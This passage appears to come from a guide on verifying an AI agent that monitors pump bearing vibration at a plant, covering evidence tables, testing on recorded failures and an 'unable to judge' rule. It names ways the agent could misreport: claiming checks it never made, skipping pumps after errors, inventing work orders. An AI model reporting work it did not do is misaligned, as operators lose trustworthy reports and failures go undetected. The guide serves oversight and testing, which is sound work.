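| "P-101 checked" | The historian's own log shows that the agent retrieved the readings, and the PLC shows that the pump was running | A check that never happened, or zeros from an idle pump |
| "All pumps checked" | A program compares the agent's results with the plant's equipment list | A pump that the agent skipped after an error |
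| "No fault found" | The agent recently recognised a recording of a failing bearing | An agent that retrieves readings but misjudges them |
| "Engineer alerted" | The engineer's acknowledgement | A message that was lost or ignored |
| "Work order opened" | The order's number in the maintenance system | An invented work order |

The agent has to be tested on recordings because real failures are too rare. Even if it caught 18 of 20 failing bearings in a year, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and P-101 might go years without a failure. Plant staff can replay recorded readings from a failing bearing to a copy of the agent that uses the same model, instructions and alert limits. They should also include recordings from healthy bearings, or an agent that always raised an alert would pass. Fresh recordings are best because developers may have tuned the agent on older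 ones.

The duty should also accept "unable to judge" as an honest result, provided that it reaches someone in time. Otherwise the agent can comply only by claiming a check that it could not make. For P-101, the rule might read, with invented times:

"The agent must read P-101's vibration and running status at least once a minute. A minute counts as monitored only if the historian's log shows both readings. If the pump is running and the vibration reading is missing or has not changed for five minutes, the agent must tell the control-room operator within 60 seconds that it cannot judge the bearing's condition. If the agent does not, a separate program must do so. A technician must then measure the vibration every hour until valid readings return."

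After each repair, the technician should record whether the bearing really was worn, and the plant should count every vibration trip without an earlier alert as a possible missed failure. With these two records, the plant can replace the invented percentages in the alert table with its own and adjust the limit.
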